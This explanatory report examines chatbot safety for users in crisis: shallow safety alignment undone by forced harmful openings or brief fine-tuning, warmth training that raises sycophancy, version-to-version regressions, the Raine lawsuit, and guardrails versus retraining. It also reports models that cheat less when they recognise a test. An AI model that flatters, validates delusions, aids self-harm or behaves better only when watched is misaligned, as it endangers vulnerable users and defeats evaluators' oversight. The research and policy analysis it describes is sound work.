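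None of this research involved users in crisis, but it suggests that clinicians' ideal replies may teach a model more if they include the reasons behind them, such as why a suicidal user needs an invitation to keep talking as well as a phone number. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) found that two models with identical fine-tuning could adopt different values if they had first trained on different documents about intended behavior. The same ideal replies might therefore teach one model to look after people in distress and another to refer them elsewhere quickly.

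### Safety a few words deep

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, described one way training can change too little. They compared the probabilities that models with and without safety training assigned to each token (a word or part of a word) in harmful answers. The probabilities were very different for the first few tokens and much more similar after that, a pattern they called shallow safety alignment.

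A reply's opening words strongly affected whether it was harmful. The version of Llama 2 without safety training gave harmful replies to 68.6% of 330 test requests. When the researchers forced its replies to begin "I apologize, but I cannot", the rate fell to 2.1%. When they forced safety-trained models to begin with the first words of a harmful answer, the rate of harmful replies rose from near zero to over 50%.

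Ordinary training encourages this shortcut. People who write example replies don't start a harmful answer and then refuse. In reinforcement learning, a model that always opens with a refusal almost never starts a harmful answer, so it gets little practice recovering from one. Shallow training is also easy to undo. Six rounds of weight updates on 100 harmful examples raised Llama 2's rate of harmful replies from 1.5% to 87.9%. Qi and colleagues made models more robust by training them on replies that start a harmful answer and then refuse.

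A long conversation can create the same conditions without an attacker, because the model continues from its own earlier replies. In the test with Lee's simulation delusion, a bad conversation history made GPT-4o riskier but not Claude Opus 4.5 or GPT-5.2 Instant, so those two models' training seems to have gone deeper, at least for that conversation. But most research on shallow alignment measures refusals, and a good reply to someone in crisis is rarely a refusal and has to stay appropriate throughout, including in the questions it asks after a concerned opening.

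Later work complicates the 2024 findings. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) reports that a model's internal activations can still clearly show that a reply is harmful well into the reply. The signal is strongest if software inserts the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn and reads the activations there. So a model can have the information it needs to stop and still continue. *ShallowDefend* (2026) describes a model trained to write an assessment before it decides how to respond, which spreads the effect of the training across the whole assessment. *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) still calls truly deep alignment an open challenge.

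*Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (Ri, Panigrahi and Arora, 2026) tested four reasoning models with public weights and found that turning reasoning on did not help any of them refuse both more harmful requests and fewer harmless ones. Extra reasoning also brought no average gain on K-Bench. In the four models, a simple classifier predicted whether a model would eventually refuse from its activations at the very start of its reasoning, with 76–88% accuracy on a scale where guessing scores 50%. The outcome rarely changed after the first fifth of the reasoning. Deciding this early does no harm when a request is clear-cut.

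Results for GPT-OSS-20B, one of the four, show how much a safety ranking depends on the test. *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (2026), a comparison of 32 models by researchers at Huawei, ranked it among the three safest and attributed this to its built-in reasoning. In Ri and colleagues' experiment, reasoning made it refuse more requests of both kinds. But in Salmani and Lewis's long conversations, its replies became much less safe.

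### The cost of warmth

Training can also damage a model's judgment while teaching it something that seems harmless. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) trained five models to sound warmer, using 3,667 real chatbot replies that GPT-4o had rewritten in a friendlier, more validating style without changing the content. They then asked the models medical and factual questions with known answers.

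Warmth training raised the error rate by 7.4 percentage points on average. The gap between the warm and original models was 11.9 points when users mentioned feeling sad, 11 points when they stated a false belief, and 12.1 points when they combined a false belief with an emotion. In one example, a user who feels down says he thinks the Earth is flat. The original model corrects him, and the warm one sympathizes and agrees.

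To check that warmth caused the errors, the researchers trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold style. Those models did about as well as the originals or better. Asking for warmth in the system prompt also increased errors, but less consistently. The warm models did about as well as the originals on most standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, and refused harmful requests about as often, so a developer who ran only those tests would have missed the increase in errors.

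The man who has not slept for two nights and says he is invincible also combines strong emotion with a false belief. Ibrahim and colleagues tested models on facts that anyone can look up, which is a simpler task than responding to mania. They don't claim that every way of making a model warm has this effect. But companies have a commercial reason to add warmth, as the complaints about GPT-5's coldness showed. Anthropic has reported a similar trade-off between warmth and sycophancy in Claude.

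Ibrahim and colleagues suggest training on examples of warm but honest disagreement, such as a skilled therapist's replies. Later experiments on four models offer some support for this. Models trained on warm, calming replies to disagreeable users were harder to talk into harmful answers than models trained on warmth alone.

### GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2

Stamatis and colleagues ran the same prompts on three successive OpenAI models and found that a newer model can be less safe than the one it replaces, contrary to what users generally assume.

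| Measure | GPT-5 | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful replies, suicide and self-harm | 12% | 44% | 29% |
| Harmful replies, eating disorders | 18% | 58% | 54% |
| Harmful replies, substance misuse | 31% | 54% | 45% |
| Direct answers to high-risk questions about suicide | 34% | 79% | 56% |

GPT-4o scored the replies. It had to label as harmful any reply that contained instructions, encouragement or other information that could enable the behavior, or that made the behavior seem positive or normal. It recorded warnings separately, so a reply could mention a crisis line and still count as harmful. Its instructions also described every reply as coming from a therapy chatbot, which may make a factual answer look worse than it would coming from a general assistant.

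Each harmful-reply figure rests on 1,000 replies, but these came from only ten prompts, each run 100 times, so the sample is effectively smaller than it looks. If a model switches from always answering one prompt safely to always answering it harmfully, its rate rises by 10 percentage points. Slightly more than three such switches would explain the whole increase from GPT-5 to GPT-5.1, and one and a half in the other direction would explain the improvement in GPT-5.2. Still, the order of the three models was the same on every row, including the last, which used different questions.

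Four of the six authors work for Slingshot AI, which makes the competing chatbot Ash, and a fifth received research funding from the company. Ash gave harmful replies to only 0.4% of the suicide and self-harm prompts. The conflict of interest is a good reason to be wary of the comparison with Ash, because the authors chose the tests and adapted the scoring instructions. The conflict matters less for the differences among OpenAI's models, since Slingshot AI has no obvious reason to make GPT-5.1 look worse than GPT-5.

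Other tests in the same paper showed no comparable decline. All three models responded safely to all 2,000 blunt requests about suicide, self-harm and eating disorders. In conversations that gradually pressed for dangerous information, 98.9–100% of their replies were safe. OpenAI's own mental health scores, which cover delusions and mania, fell with GPT-5.1 and recovered fully with GPT-5.2. So a model may get better at handling one kind of crisis while getting worse at handling another.

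A new version can respond less safely than the old one because developers may repeat much of the post-training with a different mix of examples, rather than just add a few corrections to the old model. Training for warmth or for more complete answers also changes the same weights that produce careful replies. Qi and colleagues cite evidence that even harmless fine-tuning can weaken safety. The Huawei researchers found that further post-training may weaken it systematically, and so may distillation, in which one model learns from another's output. Stamatis and colleagues' data do not show which of these affected GPT-5.1.

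A change in the test can also look like a change in the model. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that its latest models were more than 95% reliable in difficult long conversations about suicide and self-harm. Its May 2026 figures imply a reliability rate of at most two-thirds just before that month's update. The company may have written harder tests, or a later model may have done worse. OpenAI had warned that its future measurements might not be comparable with past ones.

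### Separating retraining from guardrails

OpenAI reported a 65% fall in undesired replies about suicide and self-harm, which reflects both retraining and added safeguards. The company attributed a 65% reduction for psychosis and mania to the model update alone, but it also expanded access to hotlines and began rerouting sensitive conversations over the same period.

Tests through a developer interface avoid this problem because they mostly leave out the product's guardrails. Stamatis and colleagues tested OpenAI's models this way, without a system prompt, so their 44% figure applies to GPT-5.1, not to what ChatGPT users saw. A test in the app measures the whole product but can't show which part caused an improvement. To separate the effects of the model and the safeguards, a developer could run the same risky conversations through four combinations of the two. The table uses invented numbers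 of harmful replies per 1,000 conversations, chosen to give a total reduction of 65%.

| | Without the new guardrails | With the new guardrails |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 100 | 70 |
| Retrained model | 45 | 35 |

Retraining alone prevents 55 harmful replies and the guardrails alone prevent 30. Together they prevent only 65, because either one would have prevented 20 of the same replies. How much of the improvement is credited to retraining therefore depends on which fix comes first. Retraining gets credit for 55 of the 65 if it comes first, and for 35 if the guardrails do. A before-and-after comparison would show only that harmful replies fell from 100 to 35, which could also happen if the guardrails prevented nearly all of those 65.

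A developer would need to test roughly 6,000 independent conversations for each combination to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between 45 and 35 harmful replies per 1,000. This is feasible, since Transluce simulated more than 50,000 conversations for its study. The graders should not know which combination produced a reply, and they should record separately whether a hotline banner appeared, because a banner can help a user without changing the reply.

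OpenAI could run all four combinations, but outsiders can't easily do so because they can't switch a company's guardrails on and off or bring back a withdrawn model. Randomly withholding a safeguard from real users in crisis would be hard to justify, but a company that needs several weeks to introduce a change anyway could randomly choose who gets it first. It could also introduce the model and the guardrails a few weeks apart.

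### When models recognize a test

All these comparisons assume that a model behaves in a test as it would with a real user. Many models now write in their reasoning that a situation looks like a test. Chow (2026) reported in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* that, within a few months, Chinese models had gone from almost never doing this to doing it nearly as often as American models.

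A model can look better than it is when it recognizes that it is being tested. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a quick experiment on tasks that invite cheating. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of attempts, but in only 7% when the prompt said the task was part of a benchmark of agent behavior. The same statement barely changed the cheating rate of the previous version, Fable 5.1, which went from 57% to 53%. The author calls the result very tentative.

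Recognizing a test can also make a model behave worse, or make no difference. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) compared six models in safety tests with the same models in similar live tasks. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model only that it was in a test made no significant difference. Telling it the test's true purpose and telling it a false one moved the results substantially in opposite directions, so the results depended on what the model thought the test was about.

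In these experiments, models carried out tasks, and crisis conversations may differ. But a simulated user who reveals one textbook risk factor per message may be easy to recognize as a test, and a model might then be more careful than it would be with the student who writes that nobody would notice if she were gone. If the model mistook the same conversation for a test of over-refusal, it might be less careful. If a retrained model recognizes tests more often than the old one, comparing the two could also misstate what retraining achieved. Developers can check for these effects by adding a sentence about the test's purpose and seeing whether the replies change. Continuing real conversations, as Anthropic and the DelusionEval researchers did, gives a model fewer signs that the user is invented.

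### What happened to the users

OpenAI's and Anthropic's published results for their retrained models measure replies, not what users did after reading them. OpenAI's 65% reduction in undesired replies therefore doesn't show that 65% fewer people came to harm. The reduction could have prevented little harm if most undesired replies were merely clumsy, or much more if the ones that disappeared were the most dangerous.

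Suicide is too rare, and companies learn of too few cases, for it to be a practical measure of a single update. A developer could instead ask consenting users a day after the conversation whether they had slept, contacted a crisis service or told anyone how they felt, and compare people who received the new model early with those who received it late. In 2017, Koko asked its users a similar question within hours, and fewer than half answered.

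## The argument that added safeguards leave the cause of harm in place

After Adam Raine's parents sued OpenAI, the company announced parental controls, content filters and an advisory council. In the amended complaint of October 2025, the family's lawyers at Edelson PC dismissed its new measures as "cosmetic changes". Many critics of chatbot companies share the reasoning behind that phrase, which has four premises:

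1. The harm came from what developers had trained the model to do, which was to agree, validate and keep the conversation going.
2. A guardrail acts only on the cases it detects.
3. The model has the same tendencies in the cases the guardrail misses, including conversations in which no message breaks a rule.
4. Developers could have trained the model differently.

If all four premises are true, guardrails alone do not fix the fault. A developer could accept that conclusion and still add guardrails. The premises do not establish the stronger claim, made by some critics, that guardrails are useless or a distraction.

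### The Raine family's account of OpenAI's rules

The family's lawyers trace the harm to the rules OpenAI writes for its models. Under guidelines that applied from July 2022, ChatGPT was supposed to refuse requests for self-harm content with a reply such as "I can't answer that". On 8 May 2024, five days before GPT-4o's launch, OpenAI replaced these guidelines with the Model Spec. Under the new rules, the model should help users feel heard, encourage them to seek support and give them crisis resources, and it "should not change or quit the conversation". In February 2025, two months before Raine died, OpenAI left self-harm off its list of disallowed content and covered it in a section on taking extra care in risky situations.

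The lawyers argue that OpenAI made both changes to keep people talking, and that every safeguard it has announced since "operates downstream from this foundational choice". According to *News Alert* (2025), a one-page summary of the amended complaint, the accusation has therefore changed from reckless indifference to intentional misconduct. Jungco (2025) reported in *Lawsuit Alleges OpenAI Relaxed ChatGPT Guardrails Before Teen’s Death* that OpenAI would not discuss the specifics but said it continually refines its systems to protect users.

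The text of the rules supports only part of this reading. The 2022 guidelines applied to content that "promotes, encourages, or depicts acts of self-harm". A student who says she feels hopeless is not asking for such content, so the guidelines may never have required ChatGPT to refuse every conversation about suicide. The February 2025 rules still prohibited encouraging or enabling self-harm, so if ChatGPT offered to draft a suicide note, it broke them. The instruction to stay in the conversation also has a clinical justification, since Judd and colleagues found that one model failed people by rarely inviting them to keep talking.

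Raine's use of ChatGPT rose sharply after the February revision. By the lawyers' count, he went from a few dozen chats a day in January to 300 in April, and the share containing self-harm language rose from 1.6% to 17%. But the lawyers also say ChatGPT was giving him information about suicide methods by January, before the revision. He might have written more under any rules as his condition got worse.

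Written rules are also only one influence on a model. If training rewards pleasing users more than following the rules, the model can learn to break the rules. The argument therefore depends less on the Model Spec's wording than on what OpenAI's training rewarded.

### Who else makes the argument, and what they ask for

Meetali Jain directs Tech Justice Law, which represents several people suing OpenAI. In a May 2026 statement from the organization, she said that remedies "cannot stop at consumer-facing interventions alone" and must also move companies away from designs centered on engagement or sycophancy.

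Jain was introducing *Designing Technology Remedies*, a guide for courts by Chapman, Cooper and colleagues (2026) that draws on nearly 100 earlier remedies from fields such as privacy, tobacco and civil rights. It sorts them into three groups. Prevention changes the product, for example by banning features that increase sycophancy, even if the developer trained the model that way unintentionally. Mitigation gives people tools such as parental controls and ways to report harm. Governance changes how a company makes decisions and who checks those decisions.

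Chapman and colleagues argue against relying on mitigation because few people use the tools, and the tools help only if a user or the company recognizes the harm. This argument resembles the second premise. But they still include mitigation among their groups of remedies and conclude that no single group is sufficient. Their prevention group also includes age checks and safer default settings, many of which leave a model's weights unchanged, so their "prevention" does not mean retraining.

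Three former officials of US consumer protection agencies, writing for Georgetown Law (2025), proposed that companies audit their training data for anything that rewards agreement or flattery, and withdraw a chatbot if they can't stop its dangerous sycophancy.

AI researchers have made this argument in general terms, without applying it to a particular death. After OpenAI withdrew a sycophantic update in April 2025, an expert told Fortune (2025) that targeted interventions might bring small improvements, but fully addressing sycophancy would require companies to substantially change how they develop and train models.

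The table compares the three most detailed sets of demands.

| Source | Model and training | External guardrails | Oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edelson PC | Delete models built from minors' conversations that OpenAI obtained without proper safeguards | Age checks, parental consent and controls, alerts to parents, automatic ending of conversations about methods, refusals that users can't bypass | Quarterly independent audits |
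| Chapman and colleagues | Ban designs that increase sycophancy or encourage overuse | Age checks, safer defaults, user and parental controls | Compliance officer, independent monitor, experiments and user surveys |
| Georgetown Law | Recall products with dangerous sycophancy, audit training data | Notify users who received harmful sycophantic replies | Named executives, independent audits, public log of incidents |

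Although the Raine family's lawyers blame the product's design, most of what they want a court to order is guardrails. In practice, a refusal that nobody can bypass would need an output filter, because users can wear down one that a model has only learned in training. Ending conversations automatically could cause the withdrawal that Saltz and Leibowicz warn against. Clinicians disagree about this, and the lawyers cite an open letter in which a group of them wanted ChatGPT to respond to any mention of suicidal thoughts by saying that it is not human and can't give the support the person needs, and by directing them to someone they trust or to 988.

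Later suits also combine the two kinds of complaint. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) lists the suits that a San Francisco court is handling together. Lawyers described eight of the suits when they asked the court to do this, and five of those eight concern deaths. All 12 suits arise from GPT-4o, according to Tech Justice Law's *Case Update*, so the model's design is a natural target.

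In October 2026, eight state attorneys general took a different approach, accusing OpenAI of presenting ChatGPT as safe when it was not (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). That charge could succeed whether the fault lay in the training or in a missing filter.

### What the April 2025 update shows

The clearest evidence that training can make a chatbot sycophantic comes from OpenAI's account of a GPT-4o update, which it rolled out on 24 and 25 April 2025 and soon withdrew for being too flattering. The update combined several changes, including a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI thinks that together they may have made the model sycophantic.

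OpenAI found that the updated model not only flattered people but also validated doubts, fueled anger and urged impulsive actions. VentureBeat (2025) cited widespread reports that the model supported delusions and destructive ideas.

The episode comes close to an experiment because the same people were using largely the same product when OpenAI changed the training, and the chatbot's behavior changed within days. OpenAI then reversed the change by restoring the earlier model. This is good evidence for the part of the first premise about agreeing and validating. It is weaker evidence that OpenAI trained the model to prolong conversations, because the company did not report rewarding longer conversations.

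OpenAI missed the problem partly because users liked the update. The company had no launch test for sycophancy, its other tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update responded well. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway. Critics describe the same mechanism when they say that training a model for approval produces a model that seeks it. However, the episode does not support the accusation that OpenAI made ChatGPT sycophantic on purpose, because the company withdrew the update even though its test users had preferred it.

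The episode can't show what caused any particular death. Raine died on 11 April, 13 days before the rollout began, so he never used the updated model. But his family's lawyers quote OpenAI's admission that GPT-4o had become "overly supportive but disingenuous" as if it described the model he used. The admission first appeared in OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, which was explaining the later update. The version OpenAI restored, which it called more balanced, is probably closer to the one Raine used.

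That version may still have been too agreeable. OpenAI acknowledged that its staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time. The lawyers also cite OpenAI's later safety tests, in which GPT-4o scored 100% on single requests for self-harm instructions but 73.5% in conversations of several turns. The lower score shows that the model itself could fail, but not that sycophancy was the reason, because safety training may have weakened as the conversation grew. The lawyers accept that this happens but call OpenAI's emphasis on it "a distraction" from the removal of the refusal rule.

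Counts from the chats are also inconclusive. ChatGPT mentioned suicide 1,275 times in its replies to Raine, about six times as often as he did, according to Fortune (2025), but some of those mentions were probably in the referrals to help that OpenAI cites in its defense.

A researcher with the transcripts could give Raine's messages to a less sycophantic model and compare the replies. That would show whether different training would have changed what he read, but not whether he would have lived. The courts may eventually have to judge the second question. Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) reports an early federal ruling in another case, in which a judge refused in April 2026 to pause a suit over a man who killed his mother and himself. That ruling concerned the suit's overlap with cases in state court and did not address whether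 different training would have prevented the deaths.

### Guardrails that do not need to detect anything

The second premise is true of classifiers, routers, banners and alerts, which all depend on detecting a sign of danger, but not of every guardrail. A break reminder appears after a long session, whatever the user has written, and a daily time cap applies to everyone who reaches it. A system prompt affects every conversation. OpenAI relied on this in April 2025, when it changed GPT-4o's system prompt on a Sunday night to reduce the model's sycophancy. It began restoring the old model on Monday.

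A more accurate premise would be that a guardrail must either detect danger or treat everyone alike. Measures that treat everyone alike must be mild, because most people they affect are not in danger. Few adults, for example, would accept a chatbot that closed every conversation after 20 minutes. A system prompt can do more without inconveniencing anyone, but it protects only users of the developer's own product.

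Developers can object that a retrained model also has to detect danger, and for some good responses it does. A model can't ask a student whether she is thinking about suicide unless it detects that she might be. But a model trained not to flatter does not need to recognize a crisis. When a man who has not slept for two nights says he is invincible, the model can tell him that nobody is, as it would tell a healthy person who was boasting. The main advantage of changing a model's disposition is that the better behavior reaches people whose illness nobody, including the model, has noticed.

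### When no message breaks a rule

In October 2026, Tech Justice Law (2026) announced lawsuits on behalf of Mariah Hill and Garrett Works, who allegedly developed psychosis over several months of conversations with ChatGPT. According to Jain, Hill longed to communicate with a loved one who had died, and Works wanted a reliable source of information. A filter would not identify either wish as a crisis.

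In an invented example, a grieving woman asks a chatbot to write what her late sister might have said about her new job. The reply comforts her, so she asks for another the next day. After a few weeks she is asking her sister for advice, and the chatbot answers in the sister's voice without mentioning that it is making the words up. Eventually she asks whether her sister is really there, and the chatbot tells her that love never leaves. As with the man who saw a pattern in prime numbers, no single reply would trigger a filter, but together the replies have helped her lose touch with reality.

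The third suit announced that day involves a similar problem, but without a diagnosed delusion. Mathias Habib, aged 15, died by suicide after three months of philosophical conversations that allegedly convinced him life was suffering. A question about a pessimistic philosopher looks like a homework question, which it usually is.

One reply is that these cases call for better guardrails, and the plaintiffs partly agree. The Habib family alleges that ChatGPT's safeguards were insufficient. Law360 reported that the California man who says the chatbot deepened his bipolar delusions also blames a lack of safeguards. Age limits might also have protected Habib without anyone having to recognize the danger in a conversation about philosophy. His father asks what the purpose is of letting a chatbot talk to children at all.

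For adults with delusions, however, much less evidence supports guardrails than retraining. A monitor could in principle check a whole conversation for a belief that keeps growing. But OpenAI's safety summaries did not cover delusions at first, and even if a filter were accurate, most of its alarms would be false. In OpenAI's tests, GPT-5 improved most on psychosis and mania after retraining, and Transluce's results for newer models suggest a similar pattern.

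The third premise is weaker for dangerous information. An output filter can prevent harm by blocking a reply that contains instructions for self-harm, even if the model tends to please users as much as before.

### Whether a model can keep its warmth

OpenAI's results show that a developer can train a model to be less sycophantic. When the Raines sued in August 2025, the company said GPT-5 was significantly better than GPT-4o on sycophancy and emotional reliance. That October, it reported further gains from retraining.

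It is harder to know what OpenAI could have done before GPT-4o's launch in May 2024, because later methods and clinical data may not have been available. Testing for sycophancy would have depended less on them. By the April 2025 update, OpenAI had researchers studying emotional reliance and mirroring but had not included their work in its launch checks.

The fourth premise also matters legally. According to the Raine family's lawyers, plaintiffs in California can prove a design defect by showing that the design's risks outweigh its benefits. OpenAI could cite the comfort many people found in GPT-4o's warmth as a benefit. The critics' case is therefore stronger if a safer model could have given those people the same comfort.

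In a post on 14 October 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that caution about mental health had made ChatGPT less enjoyable for many users who had no mental health problems. He promised a version that would behave "more like what people liked about 4o", for those who wanted it. The Raine family's lawyers took this as proof that OpenAI was still putting engagement ahead of safety, though Altman had denied that the aim was to increase usage.

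GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.2 Instant scored lower on emotional reliance than the model OpenAI retrained in October. Greater warmth may have made them perform worse, but other changes in training could also explain the lower scores.

Ibrahim and colleagues' experiments provide better evidence of the downside, since their models made more errors after learning a warmer style. But a model can be warm without agreeing with the user. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 Instant showed Lee concern while challenging his belief that reality was a simulation. A model can likewise tell the grieving woman that it is sorry about her sister and that it has been inventing her sister's words.

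Some users will still lose something, because part of what they valued in GPT-4o was probably that it agreed with them. Letting people choose a personality does not solve this, since someone who is becoming delusional may well choose the one that agrees with him.

### Useless, a distraction or not enough

Guardrails can reduce harm. In Farinhas and colleagues' simulated conversations, adding a filter made potentially harmful replies much rarer. OpenAI says its emergency change to the system prompt in April 2025 also reduced much of the harm before it restored the old model. The critics themselves want courts to order more guardrails.

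The case for calling guardrails a distraction is stronger. In an October 2025 post, Altman gave OpenAI's "new tools" as one reason the company could safely relax restrictions on ChatGPT. If a company treats its guardrails as permission to make the model less careful, the cases those guardrails miss become more dangerous.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model gives a harmful reply in 10% of risky conversations, and that a filter detects 80% of risky conversations and prevents every harmful reply in them. Out of 1,000 risky conversations, the filter reduces the number with a harmful reply from 100 to 20. If the company then relaxes the model so that it fails in 25% of risky conversations, the number rises to 50, which is still half the original but loses much of the filter's benefit. The model would have to fail in 50% of risky conversations to cancel the benefit completely.

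One post by Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, does not show that the company made this trade, and he did not say which tools he meant. An outside auditor could investigate by testing each new model without its guardrails and checking whether the models behaved worse after OpenAI added a new guardrail.

The weaker claim, that guardrails are not enough, needs less evidence. It requires only that guardrails miss some harmful conversations and that better training would make some of those less harmful, and the results for delusions support both points. It can be defended without proof that sycophancy caused any particular death. Jain makes only this weaker claim in saying that remedies cannot stop at consumer-facing measures "alone". The Raine family's lawyers seem to hold the stronger view when they call OpenAI's measures cosmetic, but their demands make sense only if a sufficiently strict guardrail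 can save lives.

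## The developers' case for defense in depth

Like the Raine family's lawyers, the developers want both external guardrails and model retraining. In August 2025 OpenAI described "a stack of layered safeguards" in ChatGPT, in which classifiers block replies that the model's training should have prevented. It called this defense in depth, which means using several safeguards so that one can catch what another misses. That December, Anthropic wrote that it used "a combination of model training and product interventions".

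Google takes a similar approach. In *An update on our mental health work*, Bell and Richardson (2026) announced that when Gemini detects a possible suicide or self-harm crisis, it would show a panel that lets the user contact a hotline with one touch. The option to get help stays visible for the rest of the conversation. Google has also trained Gemini not to reinforce false beliefs and to gently distinguish a person's experience from objective fact. Google gave no measurements of either change.

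Some other companies have published less. Saltz and Leibowicz found that xAI prohibits its chatbot, Grok, from promoting self-harm, but that Grok reportedly shows crisis resources inconsistently. They found no mention of self-harm in the terms of use for DeepSeek, a Chinese company.

### Catching what training misses

Developers favor defense in depth mainly because training never works perfectly. OpenAI's rules prohibited its models from being sycophantic, yet the April 2025 update to GPT-4o made the model sycophantic. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at the company, told Fortune he found it concerning that OpenAI had deployed a model whose goals so clearly differed from the ones the company wanted.

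OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) explains how the company's second layer works for self-harm. Small, fast classifiers first flag any text that might concern it. A slower model called Safety Reasoner then assesses the flagged text against OpenAI's written policy. The first stage can produce many false alarms because the second stage reviews them. In some launches, safety reasoning has used as much as 16% of the total computing power. To avoid delays, OpenAI sometimes runs the slow check in the background while the conversation continues. OpenAI does not say whether it does this for self-harm, where a user might read a dangerous reply before the check finishes.

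The weakness in this argument is that the failures left after training probably include many indirect messages and slowly growing delusions, which filters also tend to miss. OpenAI wrote in August 2025 that safeguards "are strongest when every element works as intended", but the case for layers depends on how well the others work when one fails.

### Changing the rules quickly

Developers can also change a guardrail faster than a model. A filter's threshold is a single number that an engineer can change in hours. Retraining takes longer, and OpenAI released only five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year. When it withdrew the last one, it first made an emergency change to the system prompt, then took about 24 hours to restore the previous model. Restoring an old model is also quick, but it helps only if the old model was better.

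Changing what a filter looks for can be slow, however. A traditional classifier is trained on thousands of labeled examples, not on the policy used to label them, so a new policy means retraining it. Safety Reasoner takes the policy as input each time it runs, so OpenAI can change the rules by rewriting the text. The company often launches a model with strict rules and adjusts them as it learns about the risks. It concedes that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still be more accurate than Safety Reasoner.

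Anthropic can change a reply even faster by automatically adding instructions to Claude's system prompt during a conversation when a classifier detects a problem. The company gives spam and malware as examples, but developers could use the same method to instruct a model to ask a user directly about suicide.

Speed helps only if a company knows about a problem and acts on it. Adam Raine's messages allegedly triggered flags for more than four months, and OpenAI could have changed how its system responded to high scores at any point. A hasty change can also cause new problems, like the extra blocks after Lyu and colleagues reworded one definition.

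### Different rules for teenagers and adults

OpenAI used to specify one ideal behavior for everyone and later added protections for users it knew were under 18. External guardrails make these protections easier to add because the same model can serve both groups, with stricter blocking for teenagers. According to OpenAI's *Keeping Users Safe in the Age of AI* (2025), a user whose age is uncertain gets the under-18 version, and adults can verify their age to get the adult version. At the end of October 2026, Constantin reported in *ChatGPT teen safety* that OpenAI would also cut practical information about weapons for under-18s.

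Anthropic requires users of Claude's consumer app to be adults, which avoids a second set of rules for minors. If a user mentions being younger, a classifier flags the account for review, and Anthropic disables accounts confirmed to belong to minors.

But a single model can also learn two sets of rules. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the system card for that August's models, describes extra safety training for conversations with teenagers. An outside system then only has to estimate the user's age. So the need for different rules is a good reason to check age, but a weaker reason to put the rules themselves in a filter.

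Training had not solved the problem either. On OpenAI's difficult tests for under-18s, GPT-5.6 Sol failed to follow the rules on eating disorders about 19% of the time, compared with 1.3% for self-harm. A second layer of protection could still help a teenager asking about extreme dieting.

### Finding failures to train on

Developers can also use an external monitor to learn what to fix in the model itself. OpenAI draws partly on data from real conversations to find risks to train against. A filter that catches a bad reply can therefore protect one user immediately and many others after the next round of training.

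Developers risk fixing only what the monitor can detect. OpenAI's early safeguards concentrated on acute self-harm, and a monitor with the same focus would have produced few examples of delusions to train on. Reading a random sample of conversations avoids this bias but takes a lot of work. OpenAI estimates that one message in 2,000 shows signs of suicidal thinking, so reviewers would have to read about 200,000 messages to find 100 of them.

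Like safety summaries, monitoring also has a cost in privacy and may discourage people from disclosing a crisis.

### What outsiders can check

Regulators have their own reason to want external guardrails, because they can see whether some of them work. They can check, for example, whether an alert reached a parent. Testers found in 2026 that ChatGPT's alerts had not arrived, a result simple enough for a newspaper to report (Chakarian, 2026, *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents*). Outsiders can test the rest of the product too, but the results need more interpretation. *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk* (Bonifacic, 2026) covers tests by the nonprofit Common Sense Media, which found that the chatbot failed in five areas.

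If no alert is sent, the classifier may have missed the message, or a reviewer may have decided that it wasn't serious. The company's logs could show which happened, but outsiders can't see them. Saltz and Leibowicz found that most major developers publish policies on self-harm but document less consistently how they detect and respond to it.

OpenAI has published more about its models than about the guardrails around them. Its system cards give self-harm scores for each new model without the guardrails, so outsiders can track changes from one model to the next. There is no comparable series for the sensitivity of ChatGPT's crisis classifier. According to Constantin, OpenAI plans to publish a Community Safety Report in 2027, which would be a good place for one. Until companies publish such figures or give regulators access to their logs, guardrails will be easier to inspect than models mainly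 in principle.

### Companies that use another developer's model

Many apps run on another company's model. The app's owner may have no access to the weights, or may lack the money and expertise to retrain them. An owner in that position can realistically only switch models, write a system prompt or add a filter.

OpenAI has tried to make guardrails easier for developers to build. Its gpt-oss-safeguard models are free to download and apply whatever policy a developer writes. *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026) added ready-made policies on six subjects, including harmful body ideals, dangerous challenges and romantic or violent roleplay. Suicide was not one of the six, so developers would still have to write that policy themselves. Robbie Torney of Common Sense Media, which advised OpenAI on the policies, said that developers are often "starting from scratch".

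Some of the hardest safety decisions fall to the companies least equipped to make them. OpenAI calls its policies a starting point and urges developers to combine them with other safeguards, but it can't ensure that they do.

The argument is therefore sound for a small company that can't change the model, but a developer that can should still retrain it, because only retraining helps users of apps that add no safeguards.

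### Whether guardrails weaken the incentive to retrain

Critics also worry that guardrails make retraining a lower priority for companies. Suppose a model would give 100 harmful replies and retraining would prevent 50 of them. If a filter already stops 80, the same retraining might prevent only 10 of the remaining 20. Retraining still costs as much but appears to achieve a fifth as much, so a manager with a limited budget may put it off.

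OpenAI's record doesn't fit well with the prediction that companies that add guardrails will stop improving their models. After the sycophantic update in April 2025, OpenAI promised changes to training and system prompts along with more guardrails. That autumn it introduced the router and parental controls, and within weeks it retrained its default model. When GPT-5.1 Instant scored slightly worse on mental health and emotional reliance in November, OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) mentioned routing to safer models as a possible response. A month later, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.2 had improved in both areas.

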